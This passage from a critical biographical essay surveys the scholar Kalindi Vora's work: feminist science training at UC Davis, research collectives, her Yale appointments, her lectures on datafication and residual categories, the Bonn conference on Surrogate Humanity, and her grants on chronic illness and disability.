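A scientist could accept all of this about the egg and still not want the training. The programme taught students to spot hidden biases, but it also taught them to build projects around a political commitment. Students in the long seminar learned to design research "committed to social justice outcomes". When participants without activist experience struggled with the session on feminist critiques of objectivity, Vora and colleagues suggested teaching more about direct and collective action. Their sample reading list for the telescope session has two items, including an article on Hawaiian arguments against the telescope but no astronomer's case for building it. A researcher trained this way might know which answer they wanted before collecting any data.

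Vora and colleagues answer with the philosopher Sandra Harding's idea of "strong objectivity". They argue that values enter science anyway, when someone decides which problem matters and what might explain it. If everyone in a field shares those values, nobody notices them, and the usual checks on data won't catch them. Scientists should therefore examine their shared assumptions as well as their results. Vora and colleagues deny that this makes every group's standards equally good. Harding separates values that distort research from those that help it, and counts fairness, honesty and "advancing democracy" among the helpful ones.

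This is a good answer about choosing a research question. Somebody always has to choose, and a company that studies a profitable drug instead of a cheap one has commitments too. The answer is less convincing about outcomes. Research that starts from a political aim can still be sound, but only if the person who started it is willing to accept disappointing results.

Vora and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a scientific community becomes objective by exposing its claims to criticism from many points of view and responding to that criticism. By that standard, the programme should have recruited some people who opposed it.

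### Writing in groups

During these years, Vora also worked in groups that tried to put some of these ideas into practice. In 2018 Vora led a residential group funded by the $100,000 grant from the UC Humanities Research Institute (UCHRI). The group's members were Varma, Lilly Irani, Christoph Hanssmann, Leslie Quintanilla and Salvador Zarate, whose doctoral committee Vora had served on at San Diego. According to UCHRI's *Lab in Residence*, the group met because researchers who want to work in the public interest have few places to talk with the people their research affects.

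The group planned a "feminist science shop", which UCHRI's *What They're Reading* describes as a space where scholars, artists and activists would work together on material and political problems. Vora hoped to establish models for such shops at University of California campuses, but their 2025 CV doesn't mention a shop opening.

The six kept working together as the STAR Feminist Collaboratory. Their article "The Work of Ambivalence", published in *Feminist Formations* in 2022, is about autonomy, collaboration and care in what its subtitle calls "neoliberal universities". According to Vora's CV, all six contributed equally to the ideas, analysis and writing. The CV also lists a book by the six, *Transforming Science: Theory and Practice*, which was still forthcoming from Palgrave in July 2025.

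Vora wrote *Technoprecarious* (2020) with ten others, including the media scholar Lisa Nakamura and the writer McKenzie Wark, under the collective name Precarity Lab. "Precarity" means living or working without security. Their main claim is that digital platforms make a few companies rich while making life less secure for many people. Those who were already badly placed, such as migrants and workers in the global south, suffer most, but the insecurity also spreads to the better-off people who produce digital technology. The point about workers in the global south is close to what Vora had written about Indian call-centre agents and programmers in *Life Support*. The point about better-off people goes further, because in that book the insecurity of workers in India helped to keep middle-class Americans comfortable.

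## Yale since 2021

Vora moved to Yale in two steps. The UC Davis Feminist Research Institute's *Thanks Not Goodbye* announced that Vora would spend 2021–22 on leave from Davis as a visiting professor at Yale. Two scientists from the advisory board, Dawn Sumner and Colleen Clancy, became interim co-directors, according to the institute's *Two Faculty Appointed Interim Co-Directors*. Vora's CV omits the year of leave and lists the Davis professorship as ending in June 2021.

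The CV gives no starting date for Vora's permanent post at Yale, but in 2022–23 Vora chaired both the Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual and Transgender Studies programme and a faculty search committee. Universities don't normally give those jobs to visitors, so the permanent appointment probably began in the summer of 2022. A February news item from UC Davis (2023) simply calls Vora a professor at Yale.

Vora is a professor of Ethnicity, Race and Migration, of Women's, Gender and Sexuality Studies, and of American Studies. Ethnicity, Race and Migration is Yale's version of ethnic studies. Its students draw on history, literature, anthropology and other subjects to study how racial groups form, why people migrate and what colonial rule left behind. For years the programme borrowed its teachers from other departments. Thirteen professors withdrew in protest in 2019 and returned after Yale gave the programme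 its own faculty positions. As interim chair in 2024–25, Vora introduced a search process while the programme was still working out how to hire.

Vora and the anthropologist Eda Pepi also founded Yale's Ethnography Hub in 2022–23 and ran a year of talks on reproductive justice. Since 2024, Vora has been a fellow of the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School centre that studies law and technology. These titles are from Vora's CV as of July 2025. GESDA's profile lists Vora as chair of Ethnicity, Race and Migration, but according to the CV that term was interim and ended in 2025.

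Vora also turned "Asking Different Questions", the Davis programme for young scientists, into an undergraduate seminar. Undergraduates have even less say over a laboratory's research than the Davis trainees did, but most haven't yet chosen a laboratory.

### Data and its leftovers

In 2023 Vora gave two talks on AI and "the given world". "Data" is Latin for "things given", so Vora was presumably commenting on how readily people take a dataset for a plain record of what exists. By late 2023 they were speaking about "residues", or what the record leaves out. In the first half of 2025 they gave a lecture called "Data Work as Care Work" in Hong Kong, Hawai'i and Pennsylvania, and at Stanford.

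The lecture is about datafication, the turning of people, bodies and activities into records that computers can process. According to Stanford University's abstract, Vora starts from an old problem for historians of empire. Colonial officials wrote most of the surviving records, so peasants and servants appear in them as officials saw them, if they appear at all. From the 1980s, historians of India in the subaltern studies school tried to recover these people's lives from archives that others had built for other purposes. Vora thinks datafication raises the problem again, because someone has to choose the categories, collect the information and design the database.

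Vora uses the term "residual categories" for the things that a database misses. The term comes from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, feminist STS scholars who wrote *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a well-known book on classification. Some cases won't fit any given list of categories, so the designer usually adds a box for them, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". The box keeps the system running by giving every case a place, but the things in it may have nothing in common except that the designer didn't plan for them.

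A medical example, which isn't Vora's, shows why this matters. A woman sees her doctor about exhaustion, aching joints and a rash that comes and goes. Her blood tests are normal. The clinic needs a code to bill her insurer, so the doctor picks "other fatigue", which also covers people who are tired because they have just started working nights. Some years later, a company uses these records to train a program to detect autoimmune disease early. The company labels patients with an autoimmune diagnosis as ill and everyone else as healthy, including this woman and others like her, so the program learns to miss the people it was meant to find. More data labeled the same way would make the program more confident without correcting the error.

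Vora's conclusions for technology design are tentative. The stated aim is to "begin to explore" what it could mean for designers to challenge colonial habits, and the abstract contains no rule that an engineer could apply. One hint for designers is Vora's statement that the residues include "interdependent ways of being and knowing". A typical database gives each person a row and each attribute a column, so it leaves out relationships that nobody has named. The surrogates Vora met in India, for example, expected a lasting duty from the parents, which the clinic's terms did not cover.

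One obvious remedy is to add more boxes. This would help the woman with fatigue, but Bowker and Star's argument suggests that the longer list will still leave some people out. Another is to collect less data. That would suit somebody hiding from a violent husband or a hostile government, who may be much safer under "other". Vora wants an anti-colonial approach to data, which needs some way to tell these two people apart. Asking them would be a start, though that is hard to do with a million records.

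The lecture's title also implies that people who work with data provide a kind of care, which would make them similar to the call-centre agents and surrogates in *Life Support*. Vora may develop the point in "Submerged Histories of Datafied Labor", an article for the journal *Verge*. In July 2025 her CV listed it as forthcoming in issue 12.2, which would be the second issue of 2026 on the journal's usual schedule.

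### The ring and the border

A smart ring takes readings such as pulse, temperature and movement, which an app typically turns into a daily score. In *The datafied hand in our health* (2024), Vora uses one such ring to trace the habit of scoring bodies, partly to eugenics, the movement to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, who named the movement, also measured thousands of people to compare them. Vora draws on disability scholars, who have often criticised medicine for treating the average body as the healthy one.

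This history is a good reason to ask who set the norm, but it doesn't show that a ring does any harm. A thermometer also compares a body with a norm, and few patients mind. Vora distinguishes wearables that people have no choice about from those worn by transhumanists, who hope to extend the body's powers through technology. That distinction is more useful for judging actual devices, because someone who dislikes a ring's score can take the ring off, while someone with diabetes may not be able to remove a glucose monitor.

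Vora ends by considering how wearers might "seize rather than relinquish power" over their data. The woman with "other fatigue" could do this in a small way by showing her doctor six months of readings that clearly show her bad weeks. She would still depend on the manufacturer, which chose what to measure and wrote the formula for the score.

Public Books has published Vora's essay "The Border is a Technology—Art Can Dispute It," which was still forthcoming in July 2025. The essay appears to belong to a roundtable on *The Cybernetic Border* (2024), a book by Iván Chaar López, who was also a member of the Precarity Lab. Vora took part in a panel on the book at the 2024 4S meeting in Amsterdam.

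In his introduction to the Public Books roundtable *Borders Are War by Other Means*, Chaar López argues that the US border is now largely an information system and so extends well beyond the physical line. One of his examples is a website for finding people whom Immigration and Customs Enforcement has detained. It identifies them by number, name, country and date of birth. Another is ImmigrationOS, Palantir software that combines records on migrants from several government databases. Chaar López objects that such systems make exclusion look like a technical matter by showing officials a case to process and leaving out the person's family and neighbours.

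The magazine's one-line summary of Vora's essay is that art and "speculative imaginaries" can be sites of "dissent and intervention". Art can easily be a site of dissent, but intervention is a stronger claim, because an exhibition doesn't change any entries in the database. Art may change what voters will tolerate, but slowly and in ways that are very hard to trace. *Surrogate Humanity* had the same weakness, since its examples of resistance were also mostly works of art.

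### Bonn, and AI outside the United States

Vora was Mercator Visiting Professor for AI in the Human Context at the University of Bonn's Center for Science and Thought from May to July in both 2024 and 2025. The centre's profile of Vora links the post to Desirable Digitalisation, a research programme that Bonn runs with Cambridge and other partners, with funding from Germany's Mercator Foundation. Its researchers study how to design AI responsibly, focusing mainly on social justice and environmental sustainability.

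On 30 June and 1 July 2025 the centre held a conference on *Surrogate Humanity*, six years after the book came out. Speakers were to use the book's two main ideas, technoliberalism and the surrogate human effect, to discuss the power of technology billionaires, a new "AI Cold War" and local campaigns over generative AI. The student papers included one on Arab atheists and ChatGPT and another on feeling understood by something that can't hear.

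In the University of Bonn's *Technological Futures Now*, the organisers describe the book's argument rather cautiously. They accept that technology "may not directly cause unfreedom", but say it automates, enlarges and speeds up existing hierarchies. That claim is easier to check than the book's claims about what people imagine. A researcher could study a welfare office that had automated its decisions and see whether refusals now fell more heavily on the groups that had always done badly there. But if technology mainly speeds up what people are already doing, a government that wanted to reduce inequality could use it to do so, as technoliberals have always said.

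Vora's CV lists a keynote at the conference, "Potential Humans, Potential AIs", on 2 July, the day after the published programme ends. The programme lists no keynote, only a joint session with Atanasoski on the afternoon of 1 July, chaired by the philosopher Markus Gabriel. The date on the CV may therefore be a mistake.

In 2025 Vora also organised a conference and workshop at Yale on keywords for AI and ethics, under the heading "Global Asias", with a $15,000 university grant. In a keyword project, scholars examine what a field's common terms, such as "bias" or "autonomy", mean to different people. A further $32,000 from Yale supports Vora's research with colleagues at Cambridge and the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2025–26. This work could help answer Sarah Dillon's question of whether technoliberalism's "racial grammar" applies worldwide.

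Vora does not appear to have commented publicly on AI regulation or the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Vora's CV lists many talks on AI, such as "Antiracist AI" and "Speculative Futures in Artificial Care", but none on either subject. The closest is a keynote on technoliberalism, given in Bonn in July 2024 at a workshop for Certified AI, a German project that develops tests for AI systems.

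Vora has mostly written about why people want machines that can't refuse, and how slavery and domestic service shaped that wish. Her concern differs from the fear of losing control of AI, which is that machines will stop obeying. Someone could hold both concerns, but a perfectly obedient machine would resolve only the fear of losing control.

### Chronic illness

Vora's other main subject at Yale is chronic illness. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Vora $310,000 for 2022–25 to study how people tell the story of autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Symptoms can come and go and resemble those of other conditions, so a diagnosis may take years. The project's title also refers to "narrative medicine", which trains doctors to attend to a patient's account as closely as a good reader attends to a novel.

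In a 2021 conference paper, Vora discussed functional medicine, whose practitioners take a long life history and look in it for the root cause of an illness. Many doctors are wary of the field because many of its tests and supplements have little evidence behind them. Patients are the authority on what their illness is like to live with. Their stories can also suggest a cause, but much less reliably, because people who fall ill look back for an event that might explain the illness, and most lives include one.

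It isn't clear whether the award ran its full term. By May 2025 the NSF had cancelled more than 1,700 grants after announcing new priorities, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Nearly 300 of them were in the social and behavioural sciences, the part of the NSF that funds STS. Vora's July 2025 CV dates the award 2022–25 and doesn't mention an early end.

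The research is going into a book with the working title *Sensitive Subjects: Chronic Conditions and Care in a Time of Uncertain Medicine*, which was still in progress in July 2025. Two conference papers from 2024 suggest its themes. In Barcelona, Vora spoke about hard-to-diagnose illness as a place where "neoliberal medicine", meaning health care that follows market principles, converges with wellness culture. The two could converge because both leave patients to manage the illness themselves. A doctor with a short appointment and a set of normal test results has little to offer, while a wellness company will sell the same patient a diet and offer sympathy.

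The second paper, for a conference in Hyderabad, was called "Canaries in the Coal Mine". Miners took canaries underground because bad air affected the birds first, so the title suggests that unusually sensitive people may notice harms that will later reach everyone. Miners knew what the canary was reacting to, though, whereas doctors and patients dealing with a poorly understood illness are often still trying to find that out.

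Vora's largest project on the subject is "Enduring Conditions", with Ryan Lee Cartwright, a scholar of American studies at Davis. In 2022 the Mellon Foundation invited Cartwright to propose a project on disability, and he brought in Vora. The foundation granted $826,000 to Davis (Mellon Foundation, *Enduring Conditions*, 2022) and $640,000 to Yale (Mellon Foundation, *Yale University*, 2022), though Vora's CV gives the Yale amount as $645,000. Both grants were for 42 months from December 2022, which would take them to the middle of 2026, but the CV has the project running to 2027.

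Cartwright and Vora planned to teach joint seminars for graduate students at both universities and to hold two large summer meetings for academics and activists. Cartwright wanted to make it all "radically accessible", as he says in UC Davis' *Mellon Foundation Awards $1.5M for Disability Studies*. The meetings would have cots and couches, application forms would be shorter, and there would be money for people who could take part only a little. In the longer term, they hoped universities would hire more disabled academics.

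Illness and disability are awkward to group together, as Cartwright admits. Many disabled people aren't ill and dislike being assumed to be, and many people with chronic illnesses don't think of themselves as disabled. Disability activists have often argued that the main problem is inaccessible buildings and unhelpful employers, and that doctors should stop trying to fix disabled people. But ramps don't relieve pain or exhaustion, and people with undiagnosed illnesses usually want more from medicine. Cartwright's case for bringing the two together is partly historical. The polio epidemics of the mid-twentieth century helped to produce the disability rights movement of the 1970s, and he thinks Covid has been another "mass disabling event". He says people with long Covid have already learned a great deal from disabled people.
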